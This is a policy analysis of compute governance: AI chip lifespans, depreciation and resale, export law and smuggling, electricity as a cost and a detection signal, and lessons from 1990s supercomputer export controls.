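| Chips lost each year | Still working after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 90% |
| 3% | 74% | 54% |
| 9% | 39% | 15% |

A constant failure rate may not be realistic, since Titan's cards did well for more than two years and then failed in large numbers. Even so, 9% looks too high for permanent failures in a chip's first few years. The 15% left in the bottom row would still be a lot of hardware. The world's deployed AI chips are equivalent to roughly 44 million H100s, so 15% would be equivalent to more than 6 million, while training GPT-4 in three months would take about 8,500.

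### Where "three years at most" came from

Critics of the AI industry often claim that a heavily used GPU lasts three years at most. Goedecke traced this claim to a 2024 social media post by an anonymous investor, who quoted an unnamed Google architect. The quotation seems to come from a service that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour for interviews. Goedecke doesn't doubt that the architect was real, but points out that such interviews reward people for sounding certain. The architect gave an opinion about lifespans without any failure data to support it.

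Operators' own statements suggest instead that AI chips last many years, though operators have an interest in saying so. Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full utilisation. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100s, chips that Nvidia introduced in 2020. Goedecke notes that Amazon might have been replacing failed A100s with unused ones from a stockpile, in which case the statement would reveal little about how long individual chips last.

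Cloud companies do eventually retire old GPUs. Zeoli lists three Nvidia models that major clouds retired after about seven, eight and nine years, none of them because the chips had stopped working. Nvidia also dropped support for the V100's generation from its main programming software in August 2025, eight years after launch. Owners can keep using the older version of the software, but it gets harder to run new models on it.

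### When running a chip stops paying

The purchase price is irrelevant to whether an owner should keep a chip running, because the money is already gone. What matters is whether

income per hour > power + cooling, space and upkeep per hour.

Zeoli estimates that an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run, of which only $0.05 is power, and rents for $1.02–1.58. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour when it first offered the chip, and rents have since fallen by an average of 18% a year. If they keep falling at that rate, an A100 will stop covering its running costs in about six years, when the model is twelve years old.

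An owner who is short of power or space has a reason to retire chips earlier. An old chip is worth keeping only if it earns more than a new one would with the same power or space, after subtracting the new one's price. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, by the lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar, argues that H100s will become uneconomical in power-constrained data centres at any rental price, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips are roughly 25 times as efficient. That figure probably includes gains from software and from using numbers with fewer bits. In 8-bit arithmetic, even the newer Rubin is only about 2.7 times as efficient as the H100.

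A chip retired for this reason still works and could earn money somewhere with spare power. Chips like this are the most likely to reach a second-hand buyer in good condition.

### Michael Burry and the six-year schedule

Companies spread the cost of a server over several years of profits. If a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000 and the owner writes them off evenly over six years, the yearly charge is about $6,700. If the owner writes them off over three years instead, the yearly charge is about $13,300, and reported profits are lower for the first three years.

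Amazon depreciated its servers over three years until 2020. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) gives six years for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, although Amazon went back to five for some servers in 2025. Among companies that mainly rent out AI chips, CoreWeave uses six years, Lambda five and Nebius four. SiliconANGLE expects the largest cloud companies to settle on five.

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor who predicted the 2008 housing crash, accused big technology companies of stretching these schedules to inflate their profits. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025), the research firm Alpine Macro replied that better software had made A100s two to three times as fast as they were at launch, and that running models rarely requires the newest chips because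 a company can use more of the older ones.

Later events have mostly contradicted Burry. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that in 2026 CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s into 2029. When an earlier contract for H100s expired, the company found a new customer at 95% of the old price. Zeoli thinks six years is a reasonable lifetime but that spreading the cost evenly over those years is misleading, because an H100 bought in 2023 would earn about half its six-year income in the first two.

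Compute controls would be less effective if Burry were right. A chip that loses most of its market value in three years still performs as many operations per second as when new, so the next buyer would get the same computing power for less money.

### What old chips rent and sell for

H100 rental prices fell steeply for two years and then partly recovered. The prices below come from different kinds of contract, so small differences between rows mean little.

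| Date | H100 per hour | Type of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | over $8.00 | Rental | Zeoli |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot | Zeoli |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot | Zeoli |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract | Zeoli |
| 17 December 2025 | $2.10 | Rental index | Princeton CITP |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract | Zeoli |
| 14 September 2026 | $2.75 | Spot | Zeoli |

Kshirsagar took the December prices as evidence that rents had fallen to running costs plus a small margin, but he gives no figure for those costs. If Zeoli's figure of $0.40 is about right, an A100's rent that month, $1.35, was more than three times its running cost. CoreWeave's chief executive said in August 2026 that older chips rented for at least as much as they had years earlier, which doesn't fit the table unless he meant only CoreWeave's own contracts. The 2026 recovery also happened during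 a shortage, so it doesn't show what old chips would earn in a glut.

Reliable resale prices are harder to find than rents, but rents put a rough upper limit on them. An A100 rented out 70% of the time, at a rate that starts at $1.30 an hour and falls 18% a year, would earn about $16,000 above its running costs before the rent no longer covered them. No sensible buyer who planned to rent it out would pay more than that for the chip and its share of the server, and interest, repairs and the risk of a price crash would lower the offer. A buyer who wanted it for something illegal might pay more.

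### Who gets them

Owners move most old chips to different work before passing them on to someone else. SiliconANGLE describes a typical sequence in which a chip spends two years training leading models, two years answering users' requests, and then two years on less urgent work. The chip can stay in the same rack throughout.

Loan terms also limit the resale of chips. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that loan agreements at CoreWeave and two other AI cloud companies forbid them to sell their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. According to Zeoli, borrowers usually repay such loans over three to five years, after which they can sell more freely. If a borrower goes bankrupt before then, its lenders might sell a whole data centre's worth of servers at once.

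Kshirsagar argues that the second-hand market is too small to absorb the chips the industry will eventually discard. Most businesses rent AI services instead of buying hardware, and anyone who buys used H100s needs power, cooling, networking and staff to run them. Many of the possible buyers are therefore the same cloud companies that want to sell. If old chips stayed with those companies, a regulator could watch a few hundred firms, which is easier than watching thousands of small buyers. But a glut would push prices down until new kinds of buyer appeared, and better free models could help create those buyers. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for running open models will keep older GPUs useful, though Ornn sells data on GPU prices and benefits from interest in the market.

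Nobody publishes a reliable count of second-hand sales, but the number of chips reaching retirement must still be small. If owners kept chips for six years and sales of computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the chips retired in any year would have less than half a percent of the computing power of the new chips sold that year. If growth slowed to 20% a year and stayed there, the share would rise to about a third.

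### Used chips in export law

American export rules apply to used chips as well as new ones, and they still apply after a chip has left the United States. Sending the chip from one foreign country to another is a re-export. Passing it to a new user or putting it to a new use within the same foreign country is an in-country transfer, which may need a licence depending on the user or use. A sale inside the United States isn't an export, so it normally needs no licence, but a seller who knows that the buyer plans to smuggle the chips abroad is breaking the law.

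These rules are hard to enforce. Customs officers have some chance of noticing a chip when it crosses a border, which happens at most a few times, but they have none when a server changes owners within Malaysia or Texas. Nvidia knows who first bought its chips, but it may know nothing about the third owner.

Smugglers have already exploited resale on a large scale, though they seem to have dealt mostly in recent chips. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty to exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. They said others in the network had used straw buyers, who claimed the chips were for permitted customers. Smugglers also apparently moved $3 billion worth of chips through Malaysia, which would be about 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each. While smugglers can get new chips this way, they have little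 reason to bother with worn-out ones. Used chips would become more attractive if governments closed that route or if data centres began to discard them in large numbers.

### The leak over decades

When chips improve faster, owners discard old ones sooner, but the old chips are also further behind new ones. The next table assumes that rents fall as fast as new chips improve, running costs stay the same, and a new chip initially rents for ten times its running cost, as the A100 did. The third column assumes a fleet of constant size.

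| Yearly growth in price-performance | Years until a chip stops paying | Share of the fleet retired each year | Advantage of a new chip per dollar after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 16 | 6% | 4-fold |
| 30% | 9 | 11% | 14-fold |
| 49% | 6 | 17% | 54-fold |

Faster growth puts more old chips on the market but makes them less useful to rivals, so the two effects partly cancel out for an export control meant to keep rivals behind the frontier. At 49% growth, a rival could collect plenty of discarded chips, but the leader's new chips would perform dozens of times as many operations as old ones that cost the same when new. At 15% growth, old chips would be much more useful, but fewer would be for sale. The worst case for this kind of control is a sudden slump after years of rapid growth, when bankrupt companies might sell large numbers of fairly new chips.

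Obsolescence does not make a control on a fixed capability easier to enforce, because an H100 performs the same number of operations however good its successors are. Sixteen H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit on training as quickly in 2045 as in 2026. Under such a control, every working chip matters, and the longer old chips last, the longer inspectors have to keep looking for them. Many of the oldest would also lack any safeguards that governments later built into new chips.

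Unreliable hardware is less of a problem for a small hidden cluster than for a giant one. Meta's 54-day training run on 16,384 chips was interrupted about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on sixteen chips would be interrupted only about every four months. If old chips caused ten times as many interruptions, the small cluster would still run for almost two weeks at a time, while the large one would stop every 19 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 new GPUs would fail about that often, and that ten-minute recoveries would leave only 44% of the time for useful training. Their method of letting the other chips continue during repairs raises this to 80%, so someone with enough engineers could still make use of old chips in large numbers.

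A long halt to AI development would make old chips more important. If a treaty also stopped the production of AI chips, the supply could only shrink, though perhaps by just 10% in 20 years at the lowest failure rate above. Owners would have reason to repair chips, take parts from broken ones and keep spares. Governments would probably do better to register the chips while a few large companies still own most of them, and then to require proof that each chip leaving service was sold, moved to a monitored site or destroyed. If they waited until after prices crashed, they would have to trace chips that had already passed through several owners.

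## Electricity as a cost and as a control point

A chip that has passed through several owners still needs electricity, which somebody has to generate or sell. Governments could try to make electricity expensive for AI, or use power consumption to find undeclared data centres. Raising the price works only if electricity is a large part of the cost of computation, and at present it isn't.

### What it costs to run an H100

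A simple way to measure the importance of electricity is to compare what a chip uses over its life with what the chip cost:

ratio = (power × hours of use × electricity price) ÷ chip price.

Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 in 2025 at $26,000. Nvidia rates the chip at 700 watts, and its share of the server and cooling brings this to about 1.4 kilowatts. Running it continuously for five years at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour would take about $4,300 of electricity, or one sixth of the chip's price. The chip's own 700 watts would account for half of that, or about a twelfth of the price, which is close to the tenth that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate.

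The 1.4-kilowatt figure is approximate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kilowatts each. Epoch AI estimates that, at peak, a site with Nvidia's newer GB200 servers draws 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs alone. The same ratio would put an H100 at 1.7 kilowatts.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last two rows use a manufacturing cost of $3,320, which TechRadar reports as an estimate by the investment firm Raymond James.

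| Assumption | Electricity | Chip price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $4,300 | $26,000 | 17% |
| Electricity at 4.5 cents | $2,800 | $26,000 | 11% |
| Electricity at 15 cents | $9,200 | $26,000 | 35% |
| Three years of use | $2,600 | $26,000 | 10% |
| Ten years of use | $8,600 | $26,000 | 33% |
| Chip sold at a 50% margin | $4,300 | $6,600 | 65% |
| Chip sold at manufacturing cost | $4,300 | $3,300 | 129% |

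Electricity looks cheap next to chips largely because Nvidia charges much more for an H100 than it costs to make. Strong competition could lower chip prices enough to make electricity a major share of the cost of compute within a few years, even if the technology of chips and power plants didn't change.

The ratio of electricity cost to chip cost is somewhat higher for all AI chips together. Epoch AI's figures for 24 types of chip add up to about $355 billion of spending from 2023 to 2025. It estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. Five years of electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $92 billion, roughly a quarter of the spending on chips. The ratio is higher partly because Epoch AI allows more power for other equipment and partly because it counts Google's and Amazon's chips at close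 to what they cost to make.

A data centre's costs also include buildings, networks and financing. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt American site, the total comes to $8.5 million per megawatt each year. The model assumes 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and equipment that runs at 71% of capacity on average, so electricity costs about $590,000 per megawatt, or 7% of the total. A tax that doubled the price of electricity would make computation at this site only 7% more expensive, and hardware gets that much cheaper in a few months.

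### Two projections that disagree

Electricity could become more important over 20 or 30 years. If service life and electricity prices stay the same, the ratio depends only on how many watts a dollar's worth of chips draws:

watts per dollar = (speed per dollar) ÷ (speed per watt).

The ratio therefore rises if price-performance improves faster than energy efficiency, and falls if efficiency improves faster.

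In Epoch AI's 2023 study, the speed per dollar of GPUs used for machine learning doubled every 2.1 years and their speed per watt every 3.0 years. At those rates, the ratio of electricity cost to chip cost doubles about every seven years, and electricity would cost more than the chip in about 18 years. Figures from Del Sozzo and colleagues imply that the ratio falls instead. Across Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, launch prices doubled about every 5 years and power ratings every 15, so the ratio halves about every 7.6 years. For the best GPU of each year, prices doubled every 3.4 years and power every 8.5, so the ratio halves in less than six years.

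| Trend, starting from one sixth | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, machine-learning GPUs | 44% | 120% | 320% |
| Epoch AI, GPUs in general | 20% | 25% | 31% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, all data-centre GPUs | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, best GPU of each year | 5% | 1% | 0.4% |

Part of the difference comes from inflation, which Epoch AI adjusted for and Del Sozzo and colleagues did not. On the Del Sozzo trend, the ratio halves every 7.6 years only if the nominal price of electricity stays flat. If electricity prices rose with inflation, the ratio would halve about every ten years.

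The choice of chips matters more. Epoch AI's sample included gaming cards, and one of them, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, had the best speed per dollar. Data-centre buyers have faced much steeper price increases than gamers. Epoch AI had price data for 33 chips and power data for 43, so its two rates don't describe exactly the same hardware. Del Sozzo and colleagues' power trend is unusually flat because 60 of their 102 GPUs are rated between 200 and 300 watts, and a standard expansion card can't easily draw more than about 300.

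It is unclear from Epoch AI's estimates whether the ratio of speed per dollar to speed per watt is rising or falling. The confidence interval for the doubling time is 1.6 to 2.9 years for speed per dollar and 2.7 to 3.3 years for speed per watt. If speed per dollar doubled every 2.9 years and speed per watt every 2.7, the ratio would fall slightly. Epoch AI's newer estimate is that speed per watt grows about 40% a year. If speed per dollar grew 49% a year, the ratio would double in 11 years. But Epoch AI has also estimated that leading chips become only 30% more cost-effective each year, and at that rate the ratio would halve in about nine years.

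To settle the question, researchers would need each chip's actual sale price and power use, weighted by sales, with prices adjusted for inflation. Epoch AI already has estimates of sales, prices and power ratings, so it could calculate watts per dollar for every quarter since 2023. But three years of data wouldn't be enough, because Nvidia's rising margins may explain much of the increase in chip prices. The data would have to include a period when those margins fell.

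Neither trend is reliable enough to project for 20 years. A rise in electricity's share still seems more likely than a fall to 1%, because margins have more room to shrink than to grow. Slower progress in chips would also raise electricity's share, since owners would keep them longer. The electricity to run an H100 for 15 years would cost about half the chip's purchase price.

### Bitcoin mining

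Electricity is already the main operating cost in bitcoin mining, where miners run specialised chips that repeat one calculation and the network pays them in bitcoin. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* found that electricity made up more than 80% of miners' cash operating costs, at a median price of 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cash costs exclude the purchase of the machines, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the ratio for an H100. Even so, doubling the price of electricity would raise a miner's cash costs by at least 80%, while it would raise the total costs of Epoch AI's model data centre by 7%. A general tax on electricity would shut down a lot of mining before it had much effect on AI.

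More efficient machines haven't reduced bitcoin mining's total power use. Cambridge's 2025 report put it at 138 terawatt-hours a year, an average of about 16 gigawatts. The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* describes a follow-up in which growth in the number of machines again outweighed the gains in efficiency. So far, AI's total power use has also grown despite more efficient hardware.

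Mining sites also show how much a government can learn from electricity use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a US Energy Information Administration count of 137 American mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts, the largest of which had 500 megawatts. The agency missed an unknown number of small sites.

### What gives a large site away

The largest AI data centres can draw as much power as a city uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November 2026 the computing equipment at New Carlisle, which Amazon and Anthropic use, could draw about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 could draw 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Abilene site 824. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

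Epoch AI made these estimates without access to the sites, using public and commercial sources such as permits, company statements and satellite images. The images show cooling equipment, whose size indicates how much heat the chips produce. Epoch AI reports that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At Colossus 2, company filings implied at least 830 megawatts for the GPU servers, while the cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of computing and the gas turbines could support about 900. The turbines also show that a data center can generate its own power and still be easy to find.

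Connecting a large site to power also takes a long time. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* reports waits of two to four years for large transformers and nearly seven for gas turbines. A government that saw orders for this equipment could learn of a planned site years before its chips arrived.

Once inspectors know about a site, they can also measure its power use to learn what it is doing. In simulations, Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a power meter outside the operator's control can detect large training runs. If other checks fail, officials can shut down every chip in a building by cutting its power. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the last resort that makes a monitored site controllable.

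### When a cluster looks like a supermarket

Scher and colleagues note that one H100 uses about as much power as an average American home. A cluster of 10,000 therefore uses about as much as the homes in a small town, and the sixteen chips their treaty allows outside monitored facilities use about as much as sixteen homes. The next table combines this comparison with figures from Koopmanschap and Barten.

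| Cluster | Power | Similar to | Data centres worldwide at least this big | Cooling visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | 10,000 homes | 335–1,325 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | 1,000 homes | roughly 1,325–30,000 | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 H100s | 100 kilowatts | 100 homes | 10,000–30,000 | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

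A 10-megawatt data centre's steady demand resembles that of a paper mill, smelter or chemical plant, but its cooling distinguishes it. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres, and few American commercial buildings that small have a cooling tower. A 100-kilowatt cluster fits in a 12-metre container, and millions of American businesses each use about as much electricity.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated search of satellite images that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and none of the four below that size. The sample was small and came from one open-source project, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining satellite and infrared images with inspections and the records of companies that supply data centres. But more evidence won't help much if tens of thousands of ordinary buildings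 look equally suspicious.

Each year, more efficient chips make it harder to detect a given amount of computing power by its electricity use. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, the computing power of 10,000 H100s will need only 1 megawatt in about seven years and 100 kilowatts in about fourteen. If efficiency doubles every three years, these reductions will take ten and twenty years. The estimated efficiency limit for conventional chips is too distant to prevent them in either case. Power use could therefore keep revealing frontier data centres, whose power needs have been growing, while becoming useless for finding a cluster with a fixed amount of computing power.

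Spreading chips over several sites helps small projects more than giant ones. Epoch AI has illustrated how a developer could split a 10-gigawatt training run among a dozen sites, but each would still draw over 800 megawatts. If someone divided 10,000 H100s among a hundred buildings, no building would draw more than 100 kilowatts, though the slow links between buildings would make training harder.

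If a data centre runs on off-grid power, no utility has records of its electricity use. The White House has encouraged companies to supply their own power. In March 2026, according to TrendForce, seven companies including Amazon, Google and OpenAI signed a pledge to build or buy the new generating capacity their data centres need. They can do this and stay connected to the grid, but if private power plants become normal, an undeclared one will attract less attention.

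A government that wanted to break a treaty would have more options. It could withhold utility records or keep aircraft out of its airspace, though it couldn't stop satellites from passing overhead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, enough for 100,000 H100s.

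Ample power is less useful without chips, and energy-rich China is still short of good ones. But cheap electricity makes inefficient chips less of a disadvantage. If a Chinese chip matched an H100 in price and speed but used twice as much power, buying it and running it for five years would cost only about 14% more. Export controls that leave a rival with inefficient chips therefore add little to its costs unless they also limit how many chips it can get.

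### Proposals to govern AI through energy

Most proposals use electricity to find computing power rather than to ration it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements and found power monitoring in five. Scher and colleagues include power monitoring partly because governments consider electricity data less sensitive than other intelligence and may be more willing to share it. They also suggest subsidising electricity for owners who comply.

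Some energy rules already produce useful information, although they weren't designed to control AI. The European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report each year to a central database, according to theCUBE Research. That is enough power for roughly 400 H100s, so the rule covers sites that are hard to identify from a satellite. But it relies on operators to report themselves, and the threshold is 25 times the sixteen-chip limit in the draft treaty.

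The most drastic energy-related proposal is a nationwide moratorium on data centres, which arose from the dispute over electricity bills. *AI is not hiking your electricity bill* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for one, and that 70% of Americans oppose building a data centre in their neighbourhood. A ban on construction would slow the growth of computing power in the United States, but companies could still put newer chips in existing buildings or build abroad. Support might also fade if bills stopped rising.

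None of the agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare sets its limit in watts. A utility could easily check compliance with such a limit, which would keep the largest sites under supervision without updates. But it would allow more computation as chips improved. A treaty meant to prevent anyone from reaching a fixed capability would therefore have to keep lowering the limit, until inspectors had to find sites as small as a shipping container.

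## How supercomputer export controls fared from the 1990s to 2006

From 1991 to 2006, the United States limited computer exports by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials worried that hostile governments would use supercomputers to improve nuclear weapons, break codes and track submarines. In 1991 the threshold for a supercomputer was 195 MTOPS. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop was 30 to 60 times as fast as that.

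### One number for every computer

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) traces the controls to a 1984 agreement between the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers. At first the two governments kept a list of the ten or so fastest machines and coordinated their sale. Computers improved too quickly for this to work well, and in 1991 the governments replaced the list with a performance limit, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

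MTOPS, like the TPP rating for today's AI chips, was a computer's theoretical peak speed adjusted for the bit length of the numbers it processed. An exporter could calculate it from the hardware's specifications without running a program. But the rating barely reflected memory or the links between processors. Experts who met in 1997 found that a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

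The limit rose to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994 and 2,000 in January 1996, when the Clinton administration also sorted countries into four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Fastest computer sold without a licence, 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan | No limit |
| 2 | Most of Latin America, South Africa | 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Israel | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
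| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea | Almost no sales allowed |

Most of the later argument was about tier 3. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, lists the changes. The next table gives the limit for civilian buyers, which also applied to military buyers from August 2000.

| Announced | Tier 3 limit (MTOPS) | Multiple of the 1996 limit |
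|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 1 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 2.9 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 12 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 27 |

Officials mostly set these limits by looking at what manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000 they expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. The 2002 increase was reportedly a response to Intel's Itanium chip, because a popular type of server with 32 Itaniums reached 190,000 MTOPS. New desktops in 2004 ranged from 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence for export to a civilian buyer in China under the 1996 rules.

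President Clinton said in January 2001 that he wanted to end the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but a law required him to keep them. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, approved a new formula based on 64-bit arithmetic, which the United States adopted in 2006. McLoughlin and Fergusson mention critics who thought such a change would only replace one measure of speed with another.

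### The Stanford test

The 1996 limits drew heavily on the study by Goodman and colleagues, which the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned from Stanford University. The study proposed that a workable limit must be higher than the speed of the best computer foreign buyers can freely get, because the government can't control access to that computer. The limit must also be lower than the speed dangerous uses require. If no speed meets both conditions, there is no point in having a limit.

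To find the lower bound, Goodman and colleagues looked at what makes computers hard to track. Small, cheap machines are harder to track than large ones, especially when dealers sell them and owners resell them. Companies estimated that they could track anywhere from about 200 to several thousand machines. Some computers were also easy to expand, so a buyer could get a basic version well below the limit for a few hundred thousand dollars and then add processors without telling the manufacturer. Goodman and colleagues assumed that such a model became uncontrollable about two years after it first went on sale.

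Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound for a workable control limit at 4,000–5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade. They also found one group of military uses, such as developing acoustic sensors, that needed about 7,000 MTOPS, and another that needed 10,000 or more. A limit of 7,000 was therefore workable in 1995 but would probably stop being so within two years. They recommended a review at least every 12 months.

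They also noticed that the upper bound could fall. Once somebody has solved a problem on a computer of a certain speed, solving it again never requires a faster one, and better methods often make a slower one sufficient. Many military uses already required less than 1,000 MTOPS. Engineers had designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS.

### The dispute over evidence

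The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, criticised the study by Goodman and colleagues in *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998). GAO summarised the study as saying that control below 7,000 MTOPS would be too expensive, and objected that it offered no empirical evidence for this. Goodman and colleagues had not estimated what it would cost to stop computers reaching restricted buyers. They also hadn't assessed what countries such as China could do with faster computers, although that was part of their assignment. Goodman said the government didn't have the data.

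GAO found that buyers in tier 3 could not readily get unrestricted computers above 2,000 MTOPS from suppliers outside the United States. American companies dominated the market, and their Japanese and German competitors faced similar controls at home. China's own machines probably reached about 2,500 MTOPS and India's about 2,000. The Commerce Department replied that looking only at foreign manufacturers was a Cold War habit, since American computers were widely available.

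GAO was right that the study left the cost of enforcement vague. But Goodman and colleagues worried that no one could trace thousands of American computers after their sale, and GAO didn't show that anyone could. GAO also didn't try to work out the right limit, as its witness explained at the hearing published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). Officials couldn't explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS when, according to their own main study, anything below 4,000 was already uncontrollable.

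### Clusters of ordinary computers

Two years later GAO itself concluded in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) that the controls didn't work. It reported that people had built clusters of readily available computers with a combined performance of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit for tier 3. Because the rules covered each computer separately, a buyer could get more computing power than the limit allowed by networking many permitted machines and dividing the problem among them.

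Goodman and colleagues had anticipated this but largely left clusters out of their calculation. In 1995, networks between workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than the links inside an integrated parallel computer. A cluster worked well when each machine could do its part of a problem alone, but much less well when the machines had to keep exchanging results. Clusters of up to about 16 workstations could match integrated systems on many problems.

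Clusters had become much easier to build by 2000. According to GAO, clustering added only 10–30% to the price of the computers, and the necessary software was widely available. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, said that people in China and India had the expertise to build them. One of the clusters GAO pictured was at a research centre in India.

At best, these clusters performed about a third as well as the leading integrated parallel computers, and some problems couldn't be split across machines. Operators often had to schedule the work by hand because they had no manufacturer to supply the software. GAO noted that this might matter less in India and China, where skilled labour was cheap.

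GAO collected 12 ideas for improving or replacing the system, but most of them did not address clusters. One was to require licences only for computers fast enough to rank among the world's 500 most powerful. That limit would have risen automatically but would have left clusters of slower machines uncontrolled. Another was to attach monitoring devices to exported computers, but officials feared that users would tamper with them. The most direct proposal for clusters was to control the switches and cards that connected the machines. Government and industry experts thought this would be extremely difficult because factories around the world already made this equipment cheaply.

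### What the controls may still have achieved

The controls probably worked better before the 1990s. Goodman and colleagues found few cases in which a hostile country secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer during the Cold War. In 1998, observers quoted by GAO put Russia 3 to 10 years behind the West in developing computers. Russia's computer industry was also short of money and customers, so the lag is weak evidence that the controls worked.

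Even a leaky control can make computing slower and more expensive for the people it targets. They may have to buy through intermediaries, do without technical support and write their own software. The controls also gave the government legal grounds to act when it found a violation. In 1997 a Chinese weapons institute bought an American computer without a licence, and the machine went back to the United States the same year. An IBM subsidiary paid an $8.5 million fine after 17 computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Russia agreed to move the machines to a civilian centre after two years of negotiations.

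The benefits also depended on what the buyer wanted to do. In 1998 the Energy Department concluded that faster computers would help China's nuclear programme most, particularly under a test-ban treaty, because China could use data from its earlier explosions in simulations. A new nuclear state could design a simple bomb on personal computers. The controls could therefore have slowed work on advanced weapons but not on simple ones.

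Some effects of the controls were counterproductive. India had a Cray supercomputer from 1986, but the conditions of the sale kept most of its scientists from using it. Partly in response, Indian engineers built their own supercomputer from commercially available processors and introduced it in 1992. They later installed similar machines in Canada, Germany and Russia.

Nobody knows how long the controls delayed the countries they restricted. In 1998 GAO recommended that the Defense Department study how those countries used fast computers and at what speeds, but the department hadn't done so by the end of 2000. The last two reports that President Clinton sent Congress to justify higher limits didn't assess the effects on national security either. The August 2000 report mentioned 22 military uses of computers below the new limit, though the government already had a study that listed 172.

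### How similar are AI chips?

AI chips are easier to control than the computers of the 1990s in one important respect. Even supercomputers then used processors developed for workstations, so a government couldn't restrict the parts without restricting much of the computer industry. Today's leading AI chips are a separate product, so officials can control them at the few factories that make them, before the chips reach dealers and second-hand buyers.

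The links between chips are also more useful as a control point now, because Nvidia's fastest ones are proprietary. Without them, a cluster training a large model loses more of its theoretical speed than many clusters did in 2000, at least until methods for training over slow links improve further. Seventeen computers were worth smuggling to a weapons laboratory, but a frontier AI developer needs thousands of chips. A few smuggled shipments therefore do less damage to a control on frontier training, though smugglers can evidently move chips in large numbers too.

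By the Stanford criteria, however, a single AI chip is already close to uncontrollable once sold. It is small, its owner can resell it, and anyone who has one can add more. Millions exist, whereas computer companies in 1995 doubted they could track more than a few thousand machines. A rule that limits the speed of each chip but not the size of a cluster would repeat the mistake GAO identified in 2000.

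The Stanford test can also give a rough end date for a control on a fixed AI capability. Suppose a dangerous system takes 1,000 times as much computation as people can buy without anyone checking. If hardware price-performance grows by 30% a year and nothing else changes, the gap closes after about 26 years. If better algorithms also cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, it closes after about five. A control meant only to keep rivals behind can last longer, because the frontier also advances. In January 2005, for example, IBM's fastest supercomputer performed about 92 trillion operations per second, nearly 500 times the export limit of 190,000 MTOPS. Rivals weren't necessarily that far behind, since they could build clusters.

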